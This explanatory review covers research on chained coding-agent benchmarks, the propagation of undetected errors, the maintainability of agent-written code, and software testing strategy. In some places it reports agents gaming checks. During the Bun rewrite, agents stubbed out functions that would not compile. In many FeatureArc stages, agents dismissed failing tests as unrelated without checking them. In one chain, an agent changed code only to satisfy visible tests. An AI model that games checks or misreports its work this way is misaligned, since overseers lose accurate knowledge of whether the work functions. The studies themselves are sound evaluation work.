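Each BOBA-Bench task comes from a run of consecutive commits in a project's history. The commits must change both the program and its tests, and the new tests must fail before the change and pass after it. The median task changes 73 lines in three files and has two fail-to-pass tests and 45 pass-to-pass tests. A chain is 20 of these tasks in their original order.

Language models wrote the task descriptions from the developers' tests, without seeing the developers' code. Three models from different companies then compared each description with the hidden tests, and Cuadron and Gupta kept it only if all three accepted the same text. No person has reviewed the descriptions yet, a limit they acknowledge. They also point out that the projects are all in Python and often small, and that the dependence between tasks is shallower than 20 tasks in a row might suggest. In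 the median chain, the longest sequence of tasks that each use something from an earlier one has six links.

The agent receives each task in a new conversation and works on the repository as it left it after the previous task. Nobody tells it that the task belongs to a chain. After each submission, a separate program runs the hidden tests for that task and all earlier ones, except tests of behaviour that the developers later changed on purpose. The agent then receives the next task whether or not the tests passed.

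### How much of the loss is multiplication

Agents pass about 95% of tasks when they do each one separately, starting from the developers' code, but they complete only 51% of the chains, or 39% by the strict measure. A small failure rate repeated over a long chain would produce the drop to 39% even if no mistake led to another. Depending on the model, an agent with no failures so far fails the next task about 3% to 6% of the time. Over 20 tasks, that would give strict scores of 54% to 29%, close to the actual range of 56% to 28%.

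Cuadron and Gupta attribute the low chain scores to mistakes that agents miss and then build on. But a single unrepaired failure leaves a chain incomplete, so the scores can't show whether those mistakes also caused problems in later tasks.

The 95% figure needs some care because its closest match in the published results covers only tasks the agent reached after solving everything before them in the chain, which leaves out the hardest chains. In an early trial, two models starting from the developers' code never solved 20% of the tasks that ended up in the benchmark, in up to 16 attempts at each. But agents that later worked through the chains passed those tasks only 1 to 4 percentage points less often than the others, so something other than difficulty probably caused most of the early failures.

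| Model | Tasks passed in the chain | Whole chains | Strict whole chains | Chains with a regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 84.0% | 66.7% | 55.8% | 22.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.2% | 53.2% | 38.7% | 35.1% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 73.9% | 51.1% | 40.9% | 30.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 66.2% | 39.2% | 27.5% | 42.4% |

The first column is much lower than 95%, largely because a task counts as passed only if the tests left failing by earlier tasks also pass. Across all ten models, 27% of the tasks did not count as passed. In about two-thirds of those, the agent made no new mistake, but an old failure remained. One mistake can therefore lower the score many times, as with precision in SWE-Milestone.

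Three Claude models, including Opus 5.5, could reproduce 14% to 19% of sampled code changes almost word for word when given the beginning of each change. They did not complete noticeably more chains in the projects whose changes they could reproduce, though the samples are too small to rule out a benefit.

### The same task from sound and broken code

Cuadron and Gupta tested whether an undetected failure harms the next task. They took such failures from earlier runs of five models and let each agent continue as if it had passed. They counted only the next task's own tests, so a test that was already failing could not count against the agent again, as it can in ChainSWE. The agents failed the next task 22% to 30% of the time, compared with 4% to 17% after a task they had passed.

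But these two groups contain different tasks, and the tasks that follow a failure tend to be harder. Cuadron and Gupta therefore reran the same next tasks from the reference state for three of the models.

| Model | Next task failed, from the developers' code | Next task failed, from code with an undetected failure | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 13.1% | 21.8% | 8.7 (−2.2 to 20.4) |
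| GPT-6 Astra | 13.5% | 28.5% | 15.0 (5.7 to 24.8) |
| Kimi K3 | 5.6% | 25.0% | 19.4 (12.4 to 27.2) |

Task difficulty explains much of the apparent harm for two of the three models. Fable 5 failed 3.8% of the tasks that followed a pass, but it failed 13.1% of the tasks that followed a failure even when it started from the developers' code. The estimated effect of the code it inherited is the remaining 8.7 percentage points, but the interval includes zero, so inherited errors may have done Fable 5 no harm. The harm is clear for GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3.

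The comparison has some weaknesses. Each agent made only two attempts at each task from the developers' code, and Fable 5 and Kimi K3 used different reasoning settings in the two conditions. The agents also kept their old conversation when they continued from broken code but started a new one on the developers' code. This last difference probably matters little, because when Cuadron and Gupta restarted the conversation on the same broken code, the failure rate rose by 4 points for Fable 5 and hardly changed for the other two models they tried.

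When the next task did not touch the failed task's code, the difference was still 14 to 26 points. These estimates are very imprecise, but a fault can plausibly cause damage elsewhere in the project through a function call or a stored value, as the cents did in the banking program.

Agents also fail more often as earlier failures accumulate. When they carried on to the end of the chain, they failed 8% to 12% of tasks with no earlier failure outstanding and 55% to 80% with four outstanding. Failures accumulate more in difficult projects, so these figures overstate the effect of each extra failure. In the main runs, agents added a new failure in 6.6% of tasks when the repository was clean and 15.8% when it already had a failing test, which is close to the two-state model with q at 0.80.

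Agent code that works is a much better starting point. Cuadron and Gupta had each agent retry its tasks until it had working code for the first 4, 9 or 14 of them. They then ran the next task eight times from that code and eight times from the developers' code. Across eleven models, the success rate from the agents' own code ranged from 3.6 points lower to 0.8 points higher than from the developers' code, and averaged one point lower. The decrease was statistically significant for three models.

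This result covers only the projects where agents produced working code. Depending on the model, they never did so in 40 to 64 of the 140 projects, presumably the harder ones.

Cuadron and Gupta also repeated the comparison but left the earlier tasks' tests in both repositories for the agent to read and run. For the two models with reliable results, having the tests raised success by 4 to 5 points from either starting point. In ChainSWE, only agents that started from the reference state had such tests, so the tests may account for a few points of ChainSWE's gap.

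### Extending one feature

The FeatureArc benchmark follows individual features as they grow in stages. In one example, the first stage adds a function that starts a job and returns its number. The second adds a function that calls the first function and waits for the job to finish, and the third lets the job accept a file. FeatureArc has 73 features with 263 stages, from 53 projects in Python, TypeScript, Rust and Go. The median stage changes 426 lines of program code, about six times as many as the median BOBA-Bench task.

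For each stage, the agent receives a description and a list of the names its code must use. Even so, in about 140 of the 1,304 stages that failed their tests of new behaviour, the tests could not compile because the agent had left out a name they used, given something the wrong type or declared it twice. About three-quarters of the missing names appeared in the current description or an earlier one. The agent works through all the stages in one conversation. Nine of the ten agents run in the Claude Code harness and GPT-6 Astra runs in OpenAI's Codex, so the scores reflect both the model and the harness.

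The agents passed 62.7% of first stages but completed only 28.5% of features. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with 83.6% and 49.3%. Much of this drop also comes from having to pass several stages in a row. An agent that had passed every earlier stage passed the next one 70.1% of the time, and this rate did not decline in later stages. For a feature with three stages, the expected completion rate is therefore 0.627 × 0.701², or 31%.

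Agents passed the tests of new behaviour at the next stage 70.2% of the time if they had passed the previous stage, and 22.6% of the time if they had failed it. This is evidence that success at one stage depends on success at the one before, but on its own it could simply mean that some features are hard at every stage.

To test whether hard stages explained the gap in success rates, Wang and colleagues compared agents within each of the 109 stages that some had reached after a pass and others after a failure. Averaged across these stages, the success rate was 72.6% after a pass and 29.0% after a failure. Comparing agents on the same stage reduced the gap only from 48 percentage points to 44, so hard stages explain very little of it.

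The agents that failed the earlier stage are probably weaker, and an example shows roughly how much this could matter. Suppose one agent passes each stage 84% of the time and another 52%, which are roughly the best and worst first-stage scores in FeatureArc, and that failing one stage has no effect on the next. If one agent passes a stage and the other fails it, the one that passed is usually the stronger. On average, it will pass the next stage 79% of the time, and the other will pass 57% of the time.

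Ability alone would produce a gap of about 21 points between the strongest and weakest agents. The other eight are much closer together, with first-stage scores between 56% and 67%, so differences in general ability probably explain well under half of the 44 points. But an agent may be unusually bad at one project or misread one feature from the start, and this method can't separate these problems from the effect of the inherited code.

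The gap also appears when each agent is compared only with itself, but this comparison removes differences in ability and reintroduces differences in difficulty. Cuadron and Gupta hold both constant by giving the same model the same task from two starting points, so their 9 to 19 points are the better estimate of harm. The harm could well be larger in FeatureArc because each stage extends the feature the agent has just got wrong.

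Three models also read the records of failed later stages to look for the cause. They attributed 47.1% of these failures entirely to an earlier error and 25.9% partly to one. A human reviewer checked 90 of the labels and agreed with all of them.

### Why the agent's own checks miss the error

Agents in FeatureArc missed the earlier error in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, and they did not investigate much more than usual. The median number of tool calls was 4% to 18% higher after a failed stage than after a passed one, depending on the agent.

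The agents' own tests gave them little reason to look for failures. In 73.8% of stages, the agent's last test run passed, but only 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests of new behaviour, compared with 50.4% of all stages. A passing run was therefore barely informative. It was even less reliable after a failed stage, when only 24.5% of the stages that ended with a passing run were correct.

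In 321 of the 367 cases where the last test run failed, the agent explained the failure away by saying that the problem was unrelated or had been there before. It could have checked by running the same test on the code from the start of the stage, but it did so in only 23 of those 321 cases.

Testing more of the requirements helped only a little. Stages in which the agent's tests covered every stated requirement passed 54.9% of the time, compared with 42.1% when the tests covered only some. A test can cover a requirement and still check for the wrong answer. In the banking program, an agent that wrongly treats the database's amounts as dollars will write a test that checks for dollars, and the test will pass.

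Unfair hidden tests could produce the same pattern, so FeatureArc's first author examined 60 stages where the agent had tested every requirement and passed its own tests but failed the hidden ones. In all 60, the agent could have found out what the missing behaviour should be. A description stated it outright in 34 stages, while it followed from the descriptions in 12 and from the code the agent started with in 14.

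Cuadron and Gupta had models review each other's work and found that a second model does not solve the problem. The three reviewers that rejected the most code, all GPT models, accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong code but 37% to 52% of other models' wrong code. The best reviewer, Claude Opus 5.5, rejected 23% of the wrong implementations and 8% of the correct ones. In ordinary use, where about 9% of submissions are wrong, only about one in five of its rejections would be of wrong code.

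This was a hard test for the reviewers because the wrong code had already passed its author's checks. A reviewer would probably catch more of the obvious mistakes in unfinished work.

### Do agents break what already worked?

The two studies seem to disagree about regressions. Wang and colleagues call them uncommon. Only 7.3% of the runs that passed every stage's tests of new behaviour ended with part of the feature broken, and 3.3% of the runs that ended with the feature working had broken something else in the project. In BOBA-Bench, by contrast, 44% of first failures broke a previously passing test, and 23% to 43% of chains had a regression, depending on the model.

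The figures disagree mostly because they measure different things. The 44% is a share of failures, and agents in BOBA-Bench caused a regression in only about 2.5% of tasks. At that rate, the chance of at least one regression over the 19 tasks after the first is 1 − 0.975¹⁹, or 38%. The average FeatureArc feature has 2.6 stages after the first, so the chance is about 6%. The two benchmarks may therefore have found a similar risk per task in chains of different lengths, though the close match could be partly luck because their tasks differ so much in size.

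Memory may also be a factor. In BOBA-Bench, when a chain's first failure was a regression, 85% of the time the agent had broken something added in an earlier task, and it no longer had the conversation from that task. In one chain, GPT-5.6's eighth task was to add three decorators to cleo, a library for building command-line programs. These decorators are labels placed above a function to register it as a command. Two of them had to work when used alone, and GPT-5.6 made both work that way.

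The ninth task was to let programmers combine the decorators. GPT-5.6 started it in a new conversation and checked the project's history for older behaviour it should keep. It saw that the decorators were "only just added in the latest commit" and concluded that there was "no earlier decorator contract to preserve". Its rewrite stopped the decorators from working alone. All 41 visible tests for that part of the library passed, as did the hidden test for the ninth task, but two hidden tests from the eighth task failed for the rest of the chain. Five of the other nine models avoided the mistake.

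Earlier runs of the same chains, in which agents kept one conversation throughout, support this explanation. Fable 5 passed every task in 66% of chains in those runs, but its strict score on the first attempt with fresh conversations was 36%. GPT-6 Astra scored 52% with one conversation and 36% with fresh ones, and Kimi K3 scored 48% and 33%. Cuadron and Gupta warn that the two sets of runs are not interchangeable, and some settings differed. Still, the gaps are large. In SWE-STEPS, a continuing conversation seemed to do harm, so its effect may depend on the model and on how the harness presents each new request.

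Some regressions also come from the way BOBA-Bench hides tests. In lkml, another Python library, an early task called for output without a colon, and Fable 5 produced it. The project's visible tests still required the colon because the benchmark hid the developers' updated tests and its instructions forbade the agent to change any tests. Two tasks later, Fable 5 noticed the failing tests and restored the colon to make them pass, which broke two hidden tests. In a real project, the developers would have updated the visible tests, and the agent would have had no reason to make this change.

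### What one message can repair

Cuadron and Gupta also tested whether agents can fix their mistakes once told about them. After an undetected failure, the researchers told the agent that external verification had failed and asked it to fix the code, without saying what was wrong. The agent had one chance to repair it before the next task.

In the runs with one continuous conversation, five models repaired 29% to 45% of their failures this way. They failed the next task 3% to 12% of the time after a successful repair, about as often as after a task they had passed, and 23% to 31% of the time after an unsuccessful repair. The failures they could repair were probably milder, so the repair probably doesn't explain all of this difference.

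More specific messages worked better than repeated general ones. GPT-5.6 repaired 30% of its failures after one general message and 46% when the message named the failing tests. It needed about three rounds of the general message to match that, and had repaired only 54% after eight. Kimi K3 followed the same pattern.

In the main benchmark, each repair starts in a fresh conversation. Sending the message after every failed task except the last raised average chain completion from 51% to 59%, with gains ranging from 1 to 22 points. The repairs also raised the share of chains with a regression by 3 to 9 points, because the agent had to rediscover how the code worked before changing it.

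The message was always accurate because it came from the hidden tests, which nobody has in ordinary work. Cuadron and Gupta therefore tried sending false alarms to GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. The agents broke correct code in response in fewer than 2% of cases. Rejecting one correct submission in ten lowered chain completion by at most 2 points, but rejecting half of them lowered it by 11 to 13 points and undid most of the benefit. A reviewer like Claude Opus 5.5, which raises few false alarms but misses most errors, might still be useful.

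### The rewrite of Bun

Agents do finish very long jobs, which seems hard to reconcile with these results. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes one of the best-documented examples. In May 2026, the creator of Bun, a program for running JavaScript outside a web browser, used about 64 copies of Claude at a time to translate 535,496 lines of code from the language Zig into Rust. The work took 11 days and 6,502 commits. If one in every 20 steps failed, a chain that long would have no realistic chance of finishing intact.

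Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, so he is not a neutral source. But the new version is in use. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, searched a local copy of Anthropic's Claude Code and found the version number of Bun's Rust release, which had not yet come out.

The agents in this project worked under very different conditions from those in BOBA-Bench and FeatureArc:

1. Before any translation began, Sumner spent about three hours with Claude working out rules for turning Zig into Rust, then tried them on three of the 1,448 files.
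2. For each file, one agent wrote the translation, two others looked for faults in it, and another applied the corrections.
3. The Rust compiler, which rejects many kinds of memory error, reported about 16,000 errors. The agents worked through the list.
4. The agents ran Bun's existing tests, saved the error messages from each failure and made repairs until every test passed on six combinations of operating system and processor. Each full run made more than a million individual checks.
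5. Sumner merged the code only after confirming that the tests were really running.

Sumner also watched the agents for most of the 11 days and changed their instructions when something went wrong. When the agents had to make the code compile, they replaced the functions that would not compile with stubs. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject workarounds that needed a long comment to justify them, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

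Failures therefore did not stay undetected for long. On FeatureArc's levels of delegation, this was closer to level 2, where the agent learns which behaviour is wrong, than to level 4, where it learns nothing. When the full tests first ran on Bun's testing servers, 972 test files failed. Two days later, 23 did. Agents that receive this much feedback can recover from a great many mistakes, as the much smaller repair experiments suggest.

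A translation also suits this method unusually well. The old program fully defines the correct behaviour, and because Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, they worked on the new version from the first day. Someone who asks an agent for a series of new features has neither advantage, since tests for a new feature don't exist until somebody writes them.

Even so, 19 known regressions got past all these checks, and the team has since fixed them. In one, an agent set the size of a block of memory to 64 as a placeholder, where the Zig code had used 2,048. The agent left a comment saying that a later phase of the work would supply the real value, but none did. The mistake cut the number of long file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and nobody noticed until real projects reached the limit.

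## Whether correct agent code is harder to build on

The wrong placeholder in Bun was a mistake that got past every test, but code without mistakes can also cause trouble later. Suppose an agent working on the banking program copies the line that converts cents to dollars into ten pages, instead of writing one function that they all use. Every page is right and every test passes. But if the next task changes how the program rounds amounts, the agent has to find and edit ten lines, and may miss some. Programmers call this kind of problem technical debt.

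The two causes have different remedies. Better checking would catch undetected failures, while reducing technical debt would require better-written code. In BOBA-Bench, Cuadron and Gupta found almost no added difficulty in building on agent code that works. In June 2026, Patel, Hou and colleagues had reported more difficulty in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*

### How CodeThread makes two tasks from one

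Patel and colleagues' method, CodeThread, turns an ordinary benchmark task into two tasks that depend on each other:

1. The researchers take the starting code for the task and delete the bodies of the functions it concerns, leaving their names and inputs.
2. A language model describes what each function should do, and an agent writes the missing code from the description.
3. The researchers keep the agent's version only if it passes all the task's pass-to-pass tests and fails all its fail-to-pass tests. It must do what the old code did without already solving the original issue.
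4. The agent then works on the original issue from two starting points. In the human-then-agent condition it starts from the developers' functions, and in the agent-then-agent condition it starts from the agent's.

The second task, its tests and the model are the same in both conditions, so a lower success rate in the agent-then-agent condition suggests that the code from the first step is the cause.

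Patel and colleagues started with 1,377 tasks from four benchmarks, covering 78 projects and ten programming languages. They ran each of four models once per condition. Different models passed the filter on different tasks, so the main comparison uses the 406 tasks on which all four passed. The table shows how many percentage points the success rate changed when the agent built on agent code instead of human code. The task counts follow from the published percentages.

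| Benchmark | Tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 99 | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 32 | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 259 | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | 16 | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

The success rate fell in 12 of the 16 comparisons, rose in three and stayed the same in one. The largest drop, 13.1 points, is a net loss of 34 tasks out of 259. Some of the other figures reflect a change of only one or two tasks. Claude's gain on FeatBench is one task, GPT-5's 12.5-point drop there is two, and every figure for SWE-bench Multilingual is one.

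In the larger samples from each model's full results, the combined success rate fell from 53% on human code to 48% on agent code. GPT-5's rate fell by only about 1 percentage point and GLM 4.7's by nearly 9. In 454 cases, the agent succeeded from only one of the two starting points, 292 times from the human code and 162 times from the agent code. Chance alone would very rarely produce such an uneven split, so the average drop is probably real, although luck must have decided many of the individual cases.

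### Input checks and error handling

Patel and colleagues then looked for features that predicted which starting point would win, using the 405 of these cases with complete data. None of their four measures of the agent's first-step code helped: its length, the number of paths through it, how deeply its conditions are nested, and how many operators and values it contains.

When the agent's first-step code differed from the developers' code in how it checked inputs or handled errors, the odds that the agent succeeded at the second step only when building on the developers' code were 1.83 times as high (95% interval 1.15 to 2.92). The odds were also higher when the patch the agent wrote on top of its own code was longer than the one it wrote on top of the developers' code, and when the task was easier. All the features together explained only a small part of the variation in outcomes. A language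 model labelled the differences in the code. A person checked 50 of its labels for whether input checks or error handling had changed, and agreed with 48.

In one Python project, the developers' function rejects a call that passes it two lists, but the agent's version returns a result. The follow-up patch edits a different function, and a test that checks for the rejection then fails.

This is closer to an undetected failure than to technical debt in the usual sense, because the agent's function does the wrong thing and no test in the first step detected it. CodeThread's clearest finding about the code is therefore more about gaps in the tests than about correct code that is awkward to extend.

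These differences explain only some of the failures. In 30 of the 292 cases where only the human code led to success, the agent's first-step code differed from the developers' only in style, if at all. In the other 262, a judging model traced the failed test to a difference in the first-step code 54 times (21%) and found no connection 195 times. Many of those 195 were probably luck. In another 162 cases, only the agent's code led to success. If those were luck, and luck helps each starting point equally often, about 162 of the 292 were luck too. That would leave about 130 to explain, and the 54 traced to the first-step code would be a large share of them.

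### Structural erosion and verbosity

*SlopCodeBench* measures how untidy an agent's code becomes as the agent keeps extending it. It has 36 hand-written problems with 196 stages, called checkpoints. The agent starts with an empty folder, and each checkpoint describes only what the program should do, so the agent decides how to organise the code. One problem first asks for a tool that searches Python files, then for JavaScript and C++ support, and later for Go, Rust and Java support. An agent that wrote the first version around Python alone may have to rewrite much of it.

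Structural erosion measures how much of a program's complexity is concentrated in a few complicated functions. It uses cyclomatic complexity, which is roughly the number of decision points in a function plus one.

```
mass of a function = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10
          ÷ mass of all functions
```

Suppose the banking program has three functions:

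| Function | Complexity | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save a balance | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| Print the account page | 4 | 25 | 20 |
| Process a payment | 9 | 36 | 54 |

No function has a complexity above 10, so erosion is 0. An agent then implements a feature by adding four decisions and 13 lines to the payment function. Its complexity rises to 13 and its mass to 13 × √49, or 91. Erosion is now 91 ÷ (16 + 20 + 91), or 0.72. If the agent had put the same decisions in a new function, erosion would have stayed at 0. In a program this small, one function crossing the cutoff can change the result greatly.

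Verbosity is the share of lines that are wasteful or duplicated:

```
verbosity = lines flagged by a rule or copied from elsewhere
            ÷ all lines of code
```

The researchers wrote 137 rules that flag wasteful patterns, such as creating a variable only to use it once. A line that is both flagged and copied counts once.

Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded a program's main function from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints. The model handled seven command-line options with seven near-identical pairs of branches and never wrote a shared function for them.

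The researchers also measured 473 Python repositories written mostly by people. The agents' code averaged 0.68 for erosion and 0.44 for verbosity, compared with 0.34 and 0.19 for the human repositories. Erosion rose over time in 53% of the human repositories.

The human repositories are maintained projects with many different purposes, and nobody asked human programmers to solve the 36 problems, so the two sets of code are not directly comparable. The researchers also based some of their verbosity rules on habits they had seen in agents' code, which could make the agents look worse. But the differences are large, and a project's popularity doesn't seem to explain them, since the most popular human projects scored about the same as the hobby projects.

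### Does untidy code cause failures?

Even the best of the 15 models in the paper, GPT-5.5, passed every test, including those from earlier checkpoints, at only 14.8% of the 196 checkpoints. Without those regression tests, its score was 28.1%. So at about 26 checkpoints, its new work passed and the only failures were in tests from earlier checkpoints.

These scores can't show that untidy code caused the failures, because SlopCodeBench has no runs from clean code to compare them with.

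In the paper's own figures, erosion appears to have little to do with failure. The correlation between a program's erosion and the agent's pass rate at the next checkpoint was only −0.018, and changing the cutoff or the weight given to length made little difference. Erosion correlated weakly with the cost of the next checkpoint, at 0.167. A simple line count correlated more strongly with both, at −0.212 for pass rate and 0.502 for cost, perhaps because programs are longest at the late checkpoints.

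The researchers also asked three models to write cleaner code. GPT-5.5's erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but its score without regression tests also fell, from 28.1% to 24.0%. The other two models wrote cleaner code too, and on this score one did slightly better and the other slightly worse. The extra instructions may have distracted the models from the task, so this is not a pure test of clean code. Still, writing much tidier programs did not clearly make the models more successful.

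A more direct test changes the code and keeps the task the same. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (Trivedi and Schmitt, 2026) uses six pairs of repositories that behave alike but differ in tidiness. Agents created the pairs by making three clean repositories untidy and cleaning up three untidy ones. In one pair, SonarQube, a program that looks for poor coding practice, flagged 94 problems in the clean version and 2,825 in the untidy one. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, then attempted each of 33 tasks ten times on each version.

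The agent's pass rate was the same on the cleaner and the less clean code. On the cleaner code, it used 7% to 8% fewer tokens and went back 34% less often to files it had already edited. Trivedi and Schmitt work for SonarSource, which makes the code-quality tool SonarQube, so finding that cleaner code did not raise the pass rate ran against their employer's interest.

The three repositories that agents cleaned up are a weak test of the effects of tangled logic, because the clean-up removed many small faults but hardly changed the code's complexity. The study also used only one model and gave it one task at a time. Within those limits, its results agree with SlopCodeBench's that untidy code makes an agent's work somewhat more expensive but doesn't make failure noticeably more likely.

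### Why CodeThread and BOBA-Bench disagree

CodeThread's average drop of 5 points and BOBA-Bench's drop of 1 point may differ largely because the two studies had different standards for correct code. In BOBA-Bench, the agent's code had to pass the tests for every earlier task, including the new tests written for each one. CodeThread relied on the pass-to-pass tests that came with each benchmark task. Cuadron and Gupta found that 98% of SWE-bench Verified tasks have at least one such test, but only 49% of SWE-bench Pro tasks do. If a task has none, CodeThread requires only that the agent's code fail the fail-to-pass tests, which a completely broken function would do.

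CodeThread's results fit this explanation. In the full results, agent code lowered success by about 3 points on SWE-bench Verified and 6 points on SWE-bench Pro. But SWE-bench Pro also has larger tasks, so the missing tests may not fully explain the difference.

The filter can also put agents at a disadvantage. In a bug-fixing task, the developers' original function contains the bug. An agent that writes the function correctly in the first step has already solved the follow-up, so the researchers drop the task. Patel and colleagues say the filter keeps a large majority, but their full results for GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5 cover only 704 and 754 of the 1,377 tasks.

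The kind of task may matter too. CodeThread's drop averaged 4 points for fixing bugs, 6 for adding features and 8 for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). BOBA-Bench's projects are mostly small, and agents succeeded on about 95% of the tasks in its comparison from either starting point, so a difference would be hard to see. Awkward code could still hinder a large refactoring.

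CodeThread also tested older models than BOBA-Bench did, but newer models don't consistently do better. GPT-5 lost about 1 point in CodeThread, while the much newer Claude Opus 5 lost 3.6 in BOBA-Bench. No model appears in both studies, so the effect of model generation is uncertain.

Patel and colleagues expect correct agent code to become harder to build on as agents make more changes to the same project. BOBA-Bench shows no sign of this so far. After 14 tasks, the five models in its original comparison did between 3.3 points worse and 2.8 points better when they started from their own working code than when they started from the developers' code, and every interval included zero. But the intervals are wide, so a modest disadvantage could have gone undetected.

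The comparison that Pan and colleagues published in October is better placed to settle the question, because its tasks were hard enough for a difference to show. Over 1,996 pairs of runs, using five coding systems with two models, agents solved 5.6 points fewer of the new tasks from their own code than from the developers'. The size of the loss depended on whether the agent's code already failed any earlier tests:

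| Agent's own code at the start | Tasks | Change in new tasks solved, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Fails an earlier test | 1,349 | −7.6 (−9.7 to −5.6) |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | −1.4 (−4.0 to +1.1) |

When the agent's code was correct, starting from it made no clear difference. Pan and colleagues emphasise a stricter measure, which also requires the earlier tests to keep passing. After they removed the few tasks that the agent's earlier work had already solved or that they could not check, agents scored 2.7 points higher on this measure when they started from their own code (−0.5 to +6.1). That range almost rules out a disadvantage, but the range for the simpler measure in the table includes a loss of up to 4 points. The tasks were also small, with a median of 17 changed lines, so the results are weak evidence about large refactorings.

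Pan and colleagues also tested six properties of the agent's earlier change, including its size and complexity, and found that none predicted trouble with the next task. Agents were more likely to benefit from their own earlier work when it had touched functions that the next task needed to change.

Correct agent code sometimes made later tasks harder. In a library for reading schedules, the developers added Python 3 support by defining two names for the whole file, while the agent changed only the lines its task used. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next one, but code added later relied on the two names. As a result, 8 of the 10 tests for the third task failed when it was built on the agent's version. Such cases were not typical. Where the agent's earlier code was sound, agents succeeded 36 times only when building on the developers' version and 53 times only when building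 on their own.

In all these experiments, another agent builds on the code. Patel and colleagues left out human programmers because they would have had to recruit a great many. A 240-line function that takes an agent a few more tokens to work with may take a person much more time, and none of these experiments measured that.

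## Choosing what a chained evaluation should test

Pan et al. and Cuadron & Gupta could separate the effect of mistakes from that of awkward code because they chose the agent's starting code for that purpose. Designers of chained benchmarks also have to decide what the agent remembers, what happens after a failure and which score to report. Software engineers face a similar problem and have long argued about how much to test parts together when they can't test every combination.

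### The test pyramid

The usual advice is to build a pyramid of tests, with many unit tests at the bottom, fewer tests of several parts together in the middle and very few tests of the whole program at the top. Cohn, in *The Forgotten Layer of the Test Automation Pyramid*, complained that many organisations skipped the middle layer. They then had to test through the user interface everything the unit tests missed, and such tests break easily and are expensive to write and run. Martin Fowler's *Test Pyramid* describes the tests at the top as a second line of defence.

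In *Just Say No to More End-to-End Tests*, a post on Google's testing blog, Wacker (2015) argued against adding more end-to-end tests, also called system tests. Wacker accepted that these tests imitate real users better than unit tests do, but thought their slow feedback soon outweighed this advantage. The post's central claim, quoted in avdi.codes' *Google Says No to More End-to-End Tests*, is that anyone judging a testing strategy must ask how it helps developers fix bugs as well as how it finds them. According to CodeAhoy's *Unit, Integration and End-To-End Tests* (2016), Wacker suggested 70% unit tests, 20% integration tests and 10% end-to-end tests as a first guess.

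One reader objected in the comments that in a long operation "each step can be successful, and the chain is not". Another had seen faults reach customers because a team had no time to run the end-to-end tests that would have caught them. Wacker replied that a unit test takes less than a tenth of a second, so a programmer can run the tests a dozen times in a few minutes, while some teams need more than 12 minutes just to build their program.

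Google's later advice was milder. *What Makes a Good End-to-End Test?* (Bender, 2016) called end-to-end tests a critical part of a balanced mix, though slower and less reliable than other tests. Pirocanac (2021) wrote that a comprehensive set of integration tests matters as much as a solid base of unit tests. Kent C. Dodds, who teaches JavaScript testing, recommends in *write tests* making most tests integration tests. Some of this disagreement is about what the terms mean. *On the Diverse And Fantastical Shapes of Testing* (Fowler, 2021) noted that people arguing over the right shape for a test suite often don't make clear where they draw the line between unit and integration tests.

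### Rainsberger's counting argument

The programmer J. B. Rainsberger went further than Google in *Beware the Integrated Tests Scam*, published on The Code Whisperer. Rainsberger defines an integrated test as any test whose result depends on more than one non-trivial piece of behaviour being correct.

If a request to a web application passes through ten layers of code, and each layer can handle it in three ways, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible paths. With four ways per layer, there are more than a million. Rainsberger uses 100,000 tests as a round number. Writing them at ten minutes each would take 2,778 six-hour days, and running them at 50 per second would take more than half an hour. A real team might write 2,500 in a year, or 2.5% of what it needs, and wouldn't know how much of the program those tests covered.

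Testing each layer on its own would take only 30 tests, but those tests need stubs, and they can all pass even if the stubs are wrong. Kaiser and Perry argued from the same multiplication of paths that testing the parts is not enough, while Rainsberger argued from it that testing the whole can't cover what those tests miss.

The Code Whisperer's *Some Hidden Costs of Integrated Tests* quotes a reply from Dan Fabulich that very few people want to test every path with integration tests alone. Another reply, in the same site's *Integrated Tests Are A Scam*, was that testers can choose cases that cover every pair of values, and often find most defects with fewer than 1% of the possible tests. NIST's finding that failures seldom require a combination of more than a few values partly supports this. In 2023, Rainsberger apologised for the tone of *Integrated Tests Are A Scam* but still did not trust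 integrated tests.

The counting argument means a team has to choose which combinations to run. Running only a few can still be useful, because a single integration test would have caught the cents-and-dollars fault.

Chained evaluation has the same difficulty. When an agent starts the fifth task in a chain, the code for each of the four earlier tasks could be the developers' version, the agent's correct version or the agent's faulty version. That gives 3⁴, or 81, kinds of starting state. For the last task in a chain of 20, there are more than a billion.

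### The order in which parts come together

Engineers who combine parts also choose an order, and the order affects how easily they can find a fault.

In big-bang integration, developers put all the parts together at once and test the result. This saves time if the test passes. If it fails, the fault could be in any part or in any connection between two parts, and even five parts can have ten such connections.

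In bottom-up integration, testers start with the parts that depend on nothing else and add the others one at a time. In the banking program, they would test the saving function with the real database, then add the reading function. If a balance of $10.50 now appears as $1,050.00, the fault must involve the reading function, because everything below it already worked together. The disadvantage is that the whole program doesn't run until the end, so a mistake in the overall design shows up late.

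Top-down integration starts with the account page, uses stubs for everything beneath it and replaces the stubs one at a time. This shows early whether the program makes sense to a user, but the cents-and-dollars fault stays hidden until the real database replaces its stub. If a test passes with the stub and fails with the real part, either the stub or the part is wrong.

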